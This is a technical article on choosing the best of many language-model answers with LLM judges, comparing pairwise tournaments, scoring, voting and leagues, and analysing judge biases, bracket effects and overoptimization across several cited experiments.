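GPT-4o-mini's verdicts depended more on whether an answer sounded substantial than on how long it was, and it penalised answers padded with obvious filler. This may explain why Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias, while Xu and colleagues found a strong preference for elaboration in several judges.

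A judge's preference for longer answers can go unnoticed on ordinary pairs, where the longer answer is often better. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 55% of the time, and people preferred it 56% of the time. On one group of misleading pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, while people preferred it only 13% of the time.

Xu and colleagues did not ask their judges for separate scores, so their experiment cannot show whether comparing made the preference stronger, but it does show that a judge can compare answers without being strongly swayed by elaboration. Newer judges also don't always pick a winner. Gondara and colleagues asked their three judges to compare an answer with itself 4,000 times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called a tie 95.8% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 99.6%, but Nemotron only 42.3%. This test is easier than one with two different answers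 of equal quality, so it does not show that DeepSeek and Qwen would also ignore a confident tone.

Comparing answers side by side still introduces position bias. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) used language-model judges to rank AI systems, with many answers from each, and found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The comparisons were otherwise very consistent. When judges scored each answer on its own, they differed so much in which systems they favoured that, on MT-Bench questions, a single judge's reliability could not exceed 0.80 out of 1 even for a panel of recent models, however many questions it scored. When judges compared answers in both orders, the limit rose to 0.99. Judges can agree and still be inaccurate, though, for example if they all favour confident answers.

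### When forcing a choice is worth the risk

Whether a program should ask for a comparison when two scores tie depends on how often the worse answer is misleading. If the program tosses a coin, it chooses the better answer half the time. Suppose that a comparison is right in 78.5% of ordinary tied pairs, as in Landesberg's experiment, and in 36% of misleading ones, as GPT-3.5 was on LLMBar. If a share q of the tied pairs is misleading, the comparison beats the coin as long as

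0.785(1 − q) + 0.36q > 0.5,

which holds for q below 67%. If the judge chose the worse answer in every misleading pair, the limit would still be 36%. The figures come from different judges and different answers, so these limits are only rough, but they suggest that forcing a choice usually pays when misleading answers are rare.

This calculation covers one choice between two answers. In the late rounds of a knockout, the answers the judge favours have become more common, so the share of misleading pairs may exceed the limit.

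## Does the format of the tournament matter?

The format matters little when the judge is accurate and consistent, because every format then tends to pick the same draft, but it matters more when the judge confuses similar drafts or gives inconsistent verdicts. A knockout or running champion format needs few verdicts, but a single wrong one can remove the best draft. A single mistake matters less in a league, but a league needs many more verdicts and can favour a draft that is merely good at beating weak ones.

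| Format | Verdicts for 64 drafts | How a worse draft can win |
|---|---|---|
| Running champion | 63 | It enters late and wins one match by mistake |
| Knockout | 63 | The best draft loses once, or the draw is kind |
| League with ten sampled opponents | 640 | It has a lucky run or meets weak opponents |
| Round robin | 2,016 | It beats weak drafts more reliably than the best draft does |
| Fitted ratings | Any number | As in a league, but with an allowance for weak opponents |

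### Mistakes between similar drafts

*Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2018) studies a judge that is always right when two values differ by more than a fixed threshold. When the values are closer, the judge may give either answer, and the analysis assumes the most damaging answers. The model suits a judge that recognises large differences in quality but has unpredictable preferences between similar drafts.

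Suppose the judge picks the worse draft whenever two drafts are within a threshold of 5 points. Eight drafts are worth 80, 76, 72, 68, 62, 61, 60 and 59. In the first round of a knockout, 76 beats 80, 72 beats 60, 68 beats 61, and 59 beats 62. In the semi-finals, 72 beats 76 and 68 beats 59. In the final, 68 beats 72. The best remaining draft is wrongly eliminated in every round, each time by one worth 4 points less, so the winner is worth 12 points less than the best draft.

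In each round of a knockout, the value of the best remaining draft can fall by at most one threshold, because that draft can only lose to one within a threshold of it. With 64 drafts and six rounds, the total loss is at most 30 points. The champion can be several thresholds worse than the best draft even when pairings are random. In simulations by Acharya and colleagues, some large pools with values from 0 to 4 and a threshold of 1 regularly produced a champion worth 0.

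The winner of a round robin is never more than two thresholds, or 10 points, worse than the best draft. If a draft is further behind than that, every draft it beats is at most 5 points better than it, and so more than 5 points worse than the best draft. The best draft therefore beats all of those drafts, and it also beats the weaker draft itself, so it has at least one more win. Among the eight drafts above, the 80-point and 76-point drafts tie for first with six wins each, so the regret is 0 or 4 points.

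No format can guarantee a loss smaller than twice the threshold. Suppose three drafts have values of 0, 1 and 2, and the threshold is 1. The judge can wrongly prefer 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, since neither gap exceeds the threshold, while correctly preferring 2 to 0. Each draft then has one win and one loss, so the best can't be identified from the verdicts. If the drafts arrive in random order, any method picks the worst one a third of the time, for a loss of 2.

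The running champion format can do much worse than a knockout with the same number of verdicts. Acharya and colleagues construct pools in which each value is much more common than the next higher one. In one such pool of 65,536 drafts, one draft is worth 80, 15 are worth 75, 240 are worth 70, 3,840 are worth 65 and 61,440 are worth 60. The judge again picks the worse of two drafts that are within 5 points of each other. If the drafts queue in random order, the final champion is worth only 60 at least 75% of the time. A good champion faces thousands of newcomers and almost certainly loses to one that is slightly worse, which then loses to another that is slightly worse still.

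Extending the earlier recursion to five groups gives the draft worth 80 about a 91% chance of winning a knockout of the same pool. It plays only 16 matches and can lose only to a draft worth 75. Such drafts are rare at first, and drafts worth 70 eliminate most of them before they become common. In the simulations, a knockout does worse on other pools, but a running champion is the riskier choice for a long queue.

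Other methods need few comparisons and still have a guarantee close to that of the round robin. In quick-select, the program picks a random draft, compares it with all the others, keeps only those that beat it and repeats until one is left. The best draft can drop out only by losing to a draft within one threshold of it. The drafts that remain all beat that one, so each is at most one threshold worse than it. The winner is therefore at most two thresholds worse than the best draft.

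| Method | Largest loss, in thresholds | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Running champion | Can grow with N, roughly as log N / log log N | N − 1 |
| Knockout | At most log₂ N | N − 1 |
| Knockout with reserves | 3, with probability above 1 − ε | Less than N + ½ (log₂ N)⁴ ⌈(1/ε) ln(1/ε)⌉² |
| Round robin | 2 | N(N − 1)/2 |
| Quick-select | 2 | Fewer than 2N on average |
| Quick-select combined with knockout | 2, with probability above 1 − ε | Proportional to N log(1/ε) |

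The knockout with reserves sets aside some randomly chosen survivors before each round and ends with a round robin among them. It is useful only for very large pools. With 64 drafts and ε at 10%, it would have to set aside 139 drafts, more than there are, so it would be a round robin.

Quick-select needs fewer than 128 comparisons for 64 drafts, on average, if the judge's verdict on each pair is fixed in advance. A judge that chose its verdicts in response to earlier matches could force quick-select to make all 2,016 possible comparisons. A language model that sees only the two drafts it is comparing cannot do this, so quick-select seems like a good choice for such a judge.

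All these guarantees assume that the judge never errs about a large difference. If the judge mistakes a very poor draft for an excellent one, the winner can be far worse than the guarantees allow.

### When the draw decides

The eight drafts also show how the result can depend on the pairings. The draft worth 80 beats the one worth 72, which beats the one worth 76, which beats the one worth 80. Each of the three loses to one of the others, so the draw decides which wins. In any such cycle, if two drafts play first and the winner meets the third, the third always wins.

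With random pairings, the eight drafts produce these champions:

| Champion's true value | Share of all brackets |
|---|---|
| 80 | 30% |
| 76 | 55% |
| 72 | 11% |
| 68 | 4% |

The judge's verdicts are the same in every bracket, so whoever chooses the pairings can make any of these four drafts win. The bracket above was one of the unlucky 4% of brackets. Regret averages 3.6 points over all brackets, compared with 2 points for a round robin that breaks its tie at random. Drawing the pairings at random makes the worst outcome unlikely, although the cycle remains.

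A round robin's result does not depend on the draw, but finding its winner can take many comparisons. *An Optimal Algorithm for Finding Champions in Tournament Graphs* (Beretta, Nardini and colleagues, 2021) proves that the number needed depends on how many matches the winner loses. If the verdicts contain no cycles, the winner loses none, and a knockout is enough. If the winner of N candidates loses ℓ matches, any algorithm needs a number of comparisons at least proportional to ℓ × N, and the paper's algorithm achieves this without knowing ℓ beforehand. In tests on choosing the best answer to a question, it found the round robin's winner up to 13 times faster than playing every match. A program can therefore often get the result of a round robin with far fewer comparisons, provided that one draft beats nearly all the others.

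### What a league tolerates

Chen and colleagues' theorems about knockouts require the judge to favour the correct answer in every mixed pair. Their theorem about leagues replaces this with a condition on averages. Define an answer's win rate as its chance of beating a random answer from the same generator. Chen and colleagues assume that some correct answers, which they call correct-and-strong, have win rates at least Δ higher than that of any incorrect answer, and that the generator produces such an answer with probability at least s. Other correct answers may have any win rate. If each of N candidates meets K random opponents, then

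P(wrong winner) ≤ (1 − s)ᴺ + 2N exp(−KΔ²/8) + 2N exp(−(N − 1)Δ²/8).

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no correct-and-strong answer. The second covers the risk that a candidate's sampled opponents misrepresent the pool or that its matches go unusually well or badly. The third covers the risk that the pool itself misrepresents the generator's answers. If none of these happens, every measured win rate is within Δ/2 of the true one, so a correct-and-strong answer finishes ahead of all incorrect ones.

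A league can therefore succeed even if the judge is always wrong about a particular pair. But an incorrect answer with an unusually high win rate breaks the assumption, and neither format is always safer. Chen and colleagues show this with two small examples. In both, the generator writes the correct answer A 20% of the time, the incorrect answer B 20% and the incorrect answer C 60%. The last two rows of the table give the results of the knockout recursion for these examples.

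| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 40% | 60% |
| A beats C | 90% | 60% |
| B beats C | 50% | 90% |
| Win rate of A | 72% | 58% |
| Win rate of B | 52% | 72% |
| Win rate of C | 42% | 40% |
| A wins a very large league | Almost always | Almost never |
| A wins a knockout of 64 | 63% | 44% |
| A wins a knockout of 1,024 | 49% | 64% |

A league measures how well a draft does against typical drafts, while the late rounds of a knockout test it against strong ones. In the first example, the judge usually prefers B to A, but A makes up for this in a league by beating the common answer C so often. In a knockout, C soon disappears, and A faces B more and more. In the second example, the judge favours A over both rivals, so A does better the longer a knockout lasts. But B beats C more reliably than A does, which helps B in a league.

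A round robin can do worse than a knockout when deceptive drafts have the highest win rate. In the earlier pool of 10% good, 1% deceptive and 89% ordinary drafts, a deceptive draft wins 79.7% of its matches on average and a good one wins 76.4%. In a round robin of 64 drafts, chance often hides this small difference, and a deceptive draft wins the tournament about 17% of the time by a normal approximation, close to the knockout's 15%. In a round robin of 1,024, each draft plays so many matches that chance largely averages out, and a deceptive draft wins the tournament over 95% of the time, compared with 62% in a knockout. At this size, the round robin uses about 500 times as many verdicts as the knockout but gives a worse result, because it measures the judge's mistaken preference more precisely.

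### The best record is too good

A win rate is a score, so choosing the draft with the highest win rate is scalar selection, and the optimizer's curse applies again. Suppose that 64 equally good drafts each play ten independent matches, which the judge decides by tossing a coin. Every draft's true win rate is 50%, but the best record averages 8.5 wins, and in 6% of such tournaments at least one draft wins all ten matches. A user who treated the top draft's record as its true win rate would overestimate that rate by 35 percentage points on average.

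More matches reduce how much the winner's record exaggerates its quality, if the judge's errors are independent from match to match. In a full round robin of 64 equally good drafts, the best record averages about 41 wins out of 63, or 65%, although each draft's expected win rate is 50%. Judging the same pairs again would reduce the exaggeration further, but would not remove wins that come from errors the judge repeats. New opponents help more with those errors, unless the judge mistakenly favours some feature of the draft itself.

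Ratings have the same problem on a different scale. A program can rate the drafts by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to a league's results. At the best fit, each draft's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has met equally often, a draft with a higher rating has a higher predicted number of wins, so ranking by rating gives the same order as ranking by wins. Ratings can change the winner only when drafts have faced different opponents, as in a sampled league. A win over a strong draft then counts for more.

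Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same kind of curve but update the two ratings after each match. The order of the matches therefore affects the result, and recent ones count for more. On the usual Elo scale, winning 85% of matches against equally rated opponents corresponds to a lead of about 300 points over them, which in the league of identical drafts is entirely due to luck. The plain Bradley-Terry fit gives an infinite rating to a draft that has won all its matches, so a program needs a rule that pulls extreme ratings towards the average. This makes the winner's rating more believable, but it doesn't change who wins if all drafts have played equally often against the same opponents.

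### What happened when the format changed

Guan and Du looked for cycles in their tournaments of eight answers, checking the preferences of each model that judged one aspect. Depending on the aspect and the model, between 89% and 98% of triples of answers were transitive. Coin tosses would make 75% of triples transitive, since only two of the eight possible outcomes of three matches form a cycle. The judges were much more consistent than chance, but at 95% transitivity, a pool of eight answers would still contain about three cycles among its 56 triples. A cycle among poor answers does no harm, and a vote among several models may be more consistent than any one of them.

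Guan and Du then redrew the bracket five times for each problem. The average score usually differed by one to three percentage points between the lowest and highest draws. The widest range was 4.3 points, or four problems, on a set of 93 competition mathematics problems. They consider these changes small compared with the differences between selection methods, but on that set the tournament led the closest rival method by only three to four points. Stable averages can also hide changes in individual problems, because a new draw may select a correct answer to one problem and eliminate a correct answer to another.

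The experiments also included two formats that are more forgiving than a knockout. In double elimination, an answer is out only after two losses. In a Swiss tournament, no answer is eliminated, each round pairs answers with similar records, and the answer with the best record after three rounds wins. The table gives results for answers GPT-5.2 wrote for two chess tasks. In the first, the model has to name a legal destination for a piece. In the second, it has to find the best move, and a chess program scores its choice in units of one pawn.

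| Format | Matches for eight answers | Legal moves | Quality of move, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% | 1.98 |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% | 1.91 |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% | 1.94 |
| Round robin | 28 | 75.7% | Not tested |

Differences among the first three formats are small and inconsistent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, double elimination was slightly ahead on both tasks, but almost all of the model's answers to the first task were correct anyway. The round robin did clearly better on the only task that included it. At least one of the eight answers was correct for 240 of the 300 problems (80%). Of these 240, the knockout picked a wrong answer on 30 and the round robin on 13. This means one format was right and the other wrong on at most 43 problems, so chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large.

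Guan and Du conclude that a knockout captures most of the available information. That is fair given how few matches it uses, since it achieved about two-thirds of the round robin's improvement over a random answer with a quarter of the matches. But a round robin would have avoided more than half of the knockout's mistakes. One reason may be that a correct answer can lose a match in a round robin and still finish first. In this experiment, the judges chose the correct answer in 87.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. At that rate, if only one of eight answers is correct, it wins all three rounds of a knockout 68% of the time. It finishes first in a round robin about 83% of the time if the incorrect answers beat each other at random.

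Chen and colleagues found smaller differences on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With the same candidates, a round robin was sometimes more accurate than a knockout and sometimes less, usually by a small amount. In both formats, the judge compared each pair four times, which protects the knockout against some fresh errors. A full round robin was also unnecessary, since with 16 candidates accuracy stopped improving once each had met four or five random opponents. The theorem would require far more comparisons to guarantee 95% accuracy. In the first example, with answers A, B and C and a Δ of 0.2, it would take about 2,400 candidates, each meeting nearly as many opponents.

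### Giving the early winner a head start

All these formats usually record only who won a match, not by how much. The economics paper *Selecting the Best when Selection is Hard* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2022) examines how an organisation should choose between two people when it sees only who did better in each of two rounds. Performance in each round is ability plus random noise. If both rounds are equally informative, the second does not improve the choice on its own, because either the same person wins both or each wins one and the results favour neither.

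The second round becomes useful if the winner of the first gets a head start in it. The challenger must then win by more than the head start to overturn the first result, and such a win is stronger evidence of ability than a narrow one. The best head start leaves the organisation indifferent between the two candidates if the second round ends in a draw after the head start is counted. It stays above zero even when noise almost completely hides the difference in ability. As that difference shrinks, the first win becomes weaker evidence of ability, but so does a narrow win in the second round.

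With normal noise and nearly equal candidates, the best head start equals the average winning margin in the first round. A single round raises the chance of picking the better candidate above 50%, and using this head start makes that increase 30% larger. An organisation that saw the margins could add them up and make the increase 41% larger, so the head start achieves nearly three-quarters of the extra gain available from seeing margins instead of only rankings.

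This improvement also gives early luck a lasting effect. In the limit where noise decides almost everything, the first-round winner is chosen 79% of the time, even though its chance of winning that round was only slightly better than a coin toss. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) extends the model to candidates who choose how hard to work. If the candidates know something about which of them is better, the stronger one works harder in the first round, and the best head start is even larger. With normal noise, or noise with thinner tails, a candidate who is lucky in the first round and unlucky in the second is more likely to be chosen than one whose luck runs the other way.

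A program comparing two drafts could give the earlier winner a head start by replacing it only if the challenger wins a clear majority of repeated verdicts. But the model assumes that the noise in each round is independent. If the first win came from an error the judge would repeat, the head start would make the wrong draft even harder to replace.

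## What happened when tournaments were run on larger pools?

In most experiments, the average winner of a knockout got better as the pool grew to 16, 64 or about 100 candidates. The clearest declines in winner quality were in leagues that entered each distinct answer only once, no matter how many drafts had reached it. It is harder to tell whether tournaments beat scoring, because most researchers gave the two methods different judges or different amounts of computing.

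### From one answer to 64

Chen and colleagues tested their knockout on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Two language models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each wrote half of the answers and gave two of the four verdicts per match. A single answer was correct about 45% of the time, and the winner of a 64-answer knockout about 55%. On a smaller part of the set, QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, judged its own answers, and its accuracy rose from 60% to 72% with 16-answer knockouts.

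The knockout was compared with majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. For the two models together, a knockout of eight answers did better than a vote among 64, with fewer model calls (40 rather than 64). For QwQ-32B, a knockout of four answers did better than a vote among 16.

Chen and colleagues left out best-of-N because it needs a separate scoring model, whose quality would affect the comparison. Their results therefore show that a knockout can make good use of a larger pool, but they don't show that comparing answers works better than scoring them.

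### Questions on which the judge prefers wrong answers

Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that accuracy should approach 100% on any question where the judge favours the right answer over every wrong one. To test this, they estimated the judge's accuracy on each question from a first round of tournaments, then ran new tournaments on the questions where the estimate was above 50% and the pool contained both right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 80% and then levelled off. Stricter cut-offs of 60% and 70% brought it closer to 100%.

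The levelling off is partly due to a second winner's curse. Each estimate of the judge's accuracy came from a limited number of verdicts, so some questions passed the cut-off because the judge got lucky. Its true accuracy on those questions could still be below one half, in which case a larger pool would not help.

When the judge's accuracy is below one half, the share of correct answers shrinks each round. An average over many questions can hide this. Suppose 45% of the answers to every question are correct. For 57% of the questions, the majority verdict is right in 70% of mixed matches, and for the rest it is right in 30%. The winner of a knockout of 64 is then correct 92% of the time on the first group and 5% of the time on the second. Average accuracy rises from 45% to 55%, as it did on GPQA, even though the tournament does far worse than a random choice on 43% of the questions. Real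 questions vary much more, so this example can't be used to estimate how many of them a tournament makes worse.

Chen and colleagues suggest that judges do well on reasoning tasks, where they can check the steps of two answers against each other, and badly where they lack the necessary knowledge. Judges may also do badly on multiple-choice questions because an answer counts as correct if it names the right option, even when its reasoning is poor, and a judge may reasonably prefer a well-argued wrong answer to a lucky guess.

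### Missing answers and missed answers

Guan and Du compared their knockout with three other ways of choosing among the same eight answers: majority voting, taking the answer scored highest by a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and approval voting. In approval voting, the models that judge the knockout's matches instead approve or reject each answer on its own, and the answer with the most approvals wins. The table gives the results for answers by GPT-5.2, in per cent except in the last row.

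| Task | Majority vote | Reward model | Approval vote | Knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 66.0 | 68.0 | 78.0 | 82.7 |
| HMMT mathematics | 26.9 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 39.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.0 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 15.0 |
| Legal chess moves | 52.7 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Quality of chess move, in pawns | 1.87 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 1.98 |

Across three answer-writing models and these five tasks, the knockout came first in 14 of 15 cases. Approval voting is the most informative comparison because it uses the same judges and aspects as the knockout. Guan and Du tested the difference between the two methods in ten cases, and in seven the knockout's lead was larger than chance would readily explain.

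However, the judges read up to about four times as much text in the knockout as in approval voting, because each match shows them two answers in both orders. Approval totals are also coarse, since five judges can give only six different totals. At least two of the eight answers therefore always tie, and a tie for first place is broken at random. The aspects mattered too, since a knockout that used one general question five times per match did worse than approval voting in nine of ten cases.

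All three methods that Guan and Du tested on pools of up to 16 answers improved as the pool grew. Going from 8 to 16 answers raised the knockout's accuracy by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points on each of the four right-or-wrong tasks, for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The next table divides the knockout's failures on pools of 16 GPT-5.2 answers into those where no answer was right and those where the knockout missed a right one.

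| Task | Pool contains a right answer | Winner is right | Success when a right answer exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 86.7% | 85.3% | 98% |
| HMMT mathematics | 43.0% | 41.9% | 97% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 15.3% | 55% |
| Legal chess moves | 81.0% | 72.3% | 89% |

On the mathematics problems, the knockout almost always picked a right answer if the pool had one, so only better candidates could improve the result much. On Humanity's Last Exam, it missed nearly half of the time when a right answer was available, partly because right answers were rare there. With 78% accuracy per match, a lone right answer in a pool of 16 wins only 38% of the time. Lucky guesses probably account for some of the misses too.

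On the chess task, increasing the pool from eight answers to 16 raised the number of problems with a legal move in the pool only from 240 to 243. Among these problems, the number where the knockout failed to pick a legal move fell from 30 to 26. Slightly more of the improvement therefore came from better selection than from better pools, although changes this small could be due to chance.

### Trained judges against reward models

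Other researchers have trained judges specifically to compare answers. One early example is PairJudge RM (2025). According to Guan and Du, it learned from a dataset of comparisons and picks solutions to math problems through knockout tournaments. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduces judges that write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. The paper gave every selector the same 32 answers to each question and measured how often the chosen answer was correct.

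| Selector | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 67.0% | 56.3% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 56.9% | 46.3% |
| Reasoning judge, 7 billion | 69.1% | 82.0% | 49.2% |
| Reasoning judge, 32 billion | 81.3% | 89.8% | 61.1% |
| Same judge, five verdicts per match | 83.0% | 91.8% | 64.3% |

The reasoning judges ran a knockout, and even the small one beat the much larger scalar reward model. But the reward model was weak on these tasks. When a version of it had to pick the better of two answers from the same three benchmarks, it was right in 55% of pairs on MMLU-Pro, but did worse than chance on MATH (46%) and GPQA (45%). Besides comparing answers, the reasoning judges had different training data and used a different amount of computing per answer, so the table doesn't show how much the knockout itself contributed. It also doesn't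 show what happens as pools grow, because all the pools had 32 answers.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten judges on pools of ten answers to problems in mathematics, coding and instruction following. Nine answers were random samples, and the tenth was the model's default answer, which it writes by always choosing the most likely next word. They scored each judge on a scale where always keeping the default answer gets 0 and always finding the best answer gets 1. Choosing at random scored −0.19, because random samples were worse than the default. The best judge scored 0.18 and the best reward model 0.11. Four of the ten judges scored below zero, so users would have done better to keep the default answer.

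The judges either compared all 45 pairs of the ten answers in a round robin or rated each answer from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues found that ratings did much worse. The same judge used both methods, but it read several times as much text in the round robin, and rating ten answers on a five-point scale produces many ties.

Accuracy on a standard test of pairs poorly predicted how well a judge chose from a pool. The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic was only 4 percentage points less accurate on RewardBench than the 70-billion-parameter version, but it scored 0.04 in the pools of ten, against 0.18 for the larger one. Zhou and colleagues point out that the answers in RewardBench pairs come from different models, so differences in style can reveal which answer is better. Answers in a best-of-N pool come from one model and look more alike.

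### Choosing programs inside a search

A judge's mistakes may do more harm in a search that builds on earlier winners. Lee and colleagues studied three agents that write machine-learning programs, AIDE, ML-Master and ForeAgent, on ten tasks. AIDE and ML-Master normally run each new program to measure its performance. The researchers instead had a judge estimate whether the new program would beat the best one so far, much as in a running champion format. ForeAgent already used a language model to judge batches of proposals in a tournament, and the researchers replaced that model. They tried two judges, their own ForeCritic and a general-purpose model called Jev, which picked the better program in only 56% of test pairs.

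| Agent | Usual method | Score with usual method | Score with Jev (56.0%) | Score with ForeCritic (79.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Running the programs | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.599 |
| ML-Master | Running the programs | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.609 |
| ForeAgent | Language-model judge | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.607 |

With Jev, all three agents' average final scores fell. With ForeCritic, AIDE and ML-Master scored about as well as when they ran every program, in a quarter of the time or less, and ForeAgent improved. These averages are only a rough guide because each agent did each task once, the tasks use different scales, and a lower score is better on three of the ten tasks.

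The losses with Jev also don't show overoptimization. The agents did worse than with their usual methods, but Lee and colleagues did not compare Jev with a random choice. In the normal model, a judge with 56% accuracy still gains about 0.3 standard deviations over a random choice when it picks from ten candidates, and running the programs or using a better judge would gain more.

ForeCritic was right 70% of the time when it compared programs that ForeAgent had selected and run in these searches, down from 79% on its test pairs. The drop may be because most of the tasks were new to it, but programs that have survived a tournament are also likely to be harder to tell apart. ForeAgent's tournament limited the effect of wrong verdicts by eliminating a program only if ForeCritic was at least 70% confident. ForeCritic judged the 91 pairs of fresh programs in both orders. About half of its verdicts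 met this threshold, and 80% of those were right.

### One judge for scores and comparisons

*Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test because one small judge, GPT-OSS-20B, both scored drafts individually and compared them in pairs. The drafts were solutions to problems from four mathematics competitions. Between 15 and 57 language models had each written four drafts per problem, so the complete pools held 60 to 228 drafts. The researchers drew random samples of 10%, 20% and 50% from these pools. The table shows the percentage of problems each method solved, averaged over the four competitions.

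| Method | 6 to 23 drafts | 12 to 46 drafts | 30 to 114 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draft | 75.5 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Highest score | 88.6 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| Knockout | 93.7 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| Majority vote | 94.4 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| Vote weighted by scores | 96.2 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| League, wins minus losses | 88.0 | 85.9 | 81.3 |
| League, Bradley-Terry ratings | 88.5 | 87.0 | 83.0 |

The knockout beat picking the highest-scoring draft by 5 percentage points in the smallest pools and by 7.5 in the largest. Picking by score barely improved in larger pools, perhaps because they also contain more wrong drafts with very high scores.

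The judge's scores were still useful, because the weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all drafts that reach the same final answer, did better than the knockout at every pool size. A single inflated score can decide best-of-N, but it has much less influence on a sum. So the knockout's lead over best-of-N does not show that comparisons carry more information than scores. Both the knockout and the weighted vote benefit when many drafts agree on the right answer, while best-of-N makes little use of that agreement.

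Yao and colleagues propose a method that combines pairwise comparisons with separate scores. For each answer, it takes the judge's average preference for that answer's drafts over the others and adds half the sum of those drafts' separate scores. It then subtracts a penalty if drafts with the same answer fare very differently against the same opponent. This method solved 97.4% of problems in the largest pools. Its advantage over the weighted vote came mostly from the hardest sixth of the problems, where it solved 84.5% and the vote solved 81.5%.

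### When more candidates made the winner worse

Both leagues in the table got worse as the pool grew. On one competition, the accuracy of the league that counts wins minus losses fell from 84% to 68%, while a random draft was right 88% of the time. A league based on Elo ratings also declined, but its ratings moved by up to 400 points after each comparison, so the last few comparisons largely decided the result.

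The leagues ranked final answers instead of drafts, and they included only the four most common answers. If 100 drafts reach the right answer and 14 reach various wrong ones, the right answer has 100 places in a knockout but only one in such a league. A larger sample adds more wrong answers to the league but gives the right one no more places. Each added wrong answer is another chance for the judge to make a mistake, so this is a form of overoptimization, but it depends on ignoring how common each answer is. The league results also suggest that much of the knockout's success came from the large number of correct drafts.

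The ranking changes when correct drafts are rare. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues used only the weakest models' drafts for the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition, and this time they let every answer into the league.

| Weakest models included | Drafts per pool | Random draft | Highest score | Knockout | League, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 11.2% | 23.7% | 9.3% | 27.0% |
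| 5 | 10 | 16.0% | 31.8% | 13.6% | 36.3% |
| 10 | 20 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 40.9% | 60.0% |
| 15 | 30 | 34.3% | 63.1% | 57.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 40 | 40.9% | 67.3% | 69.4% | 70.7% |
| 30 | 60 | 52.1% | 76.5% | 83.6% | 60.7% |

With the three or five weakest models, the knockout did slightly worse than picking a draft at random and much worse than picking the draft the same judge scored highest. This suggests that the judge preferred the wrong draft in most mixed matches, although a gap of about 2 points could be chance. The league did best in these small pools because a rare right answer starts on equal terms with the common wrong ones. But the league fell from 76% to 61% as the number of models rose from 15 to 30, even though the average draft improved. So the restriction to four answers can't be the only reason leagues decline.

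A third experiment directly varied the number of competing answers. Yao and colleagues took eight hard problems with many different answers and used 80% of the drafts, giving pools of 48 to 182 drafts. They then ranked the most common answers by comparisons alone.

| Answers admitted | Problems solved | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.6% | $0.34 |
| 4 | 85.6% | $1.85 |
| 8 | 86.2% | $8.43 |
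| 12 | 80.6% | $18.87 |
| 20 | 63.1% | $38.75 |

Accuracy rose and then fell, as in a typical overoptimization curve. Admitting more answers first adds the right one, then mostly rare wrong ones, some of which the judge prefers. Pool size mattered less than the number of answers admitted. With four answers, accuracy rose steadily from 66% to 86% as the share of drafts grew from 20% to 80%. With 20 answers, it rose from 54% to 70% when the share doubled to 40%, then fell to 63%. The exact turning points are uncertain because there were only eight problems.

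None of these studies reports a comparable decline for knockouts, whose average accuracy rose or held steady as the pools grew.

### The same judge at the same cost

No experiment described here compares a knockout with best-of-N using both the same judge and the same budget.

| Study | Largest pool | Rival that judges candidates separately | Was the comparison equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 64 | None | Not applicable |
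| Guan and Du | 16 | Approval vote | Same judges, up to four times the reading |
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | 32 | Reward model | Different judges |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10 | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Same judges, 45 comparisons against ten ratings |
| Yao and colleagues | 182 | Highest score, weighted vote | Same judge, nearly equal cost in one case |

On the eight hard problems, where judging costs were nearly equal, comparison did better than voting with half as many drafts. A league among the four most common answers used 40% of the drafts, solved 75.6% of the problems and cost $0.94 to judge. The weighted vote used 80% of the drafts, solved about 63% and cost $0.83. However, this test compared the league with a vote instead of best-of-N, and the researchers had chosen the problems partly because they produced so many different answers.

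Most of the pools were also too small to rule out a later decline. In the earlier example with 10% good and 1% deceptive drafts, the knockout's results improved until the pool reached 128, so a test that stopped at 64 would have missed the decline. Most of the tasks had answers that a program could check, and judges can often find the error in a wrong solution. Tournaments on open-ended writing, where a confident tone could mislead the judge, remain largely untested at these sizes.

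*From What to Why* (2025) describes a system that uses a knockout to cut 5,000 candidate conditions for a chemical reaction to a shortlist of 50, with a panel of language-model agents voting on each match. A candidate must win six or seven matches to reach the shortlist. If 1% of the candidates had a flaw that won them 80% of their matches against the others, those candidates would make up 15% to 23% of the shortlist.

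## What reduces the judge error that the winner carries?

Asking the same judge again averages out errors that vary from one asking to the next, but it also strengthens any consistent preference for the wrong drafts. Using different questions or different judges helps only where their mistakes differ. Correcting a bias they all share requires outside information, such as known right answers or a real test of the finalists.

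| Remedy | What it can reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same question again | Fresh errors | Extra verdicts |
| Different questions or judges | Errors they don't share | Extra verdicts |
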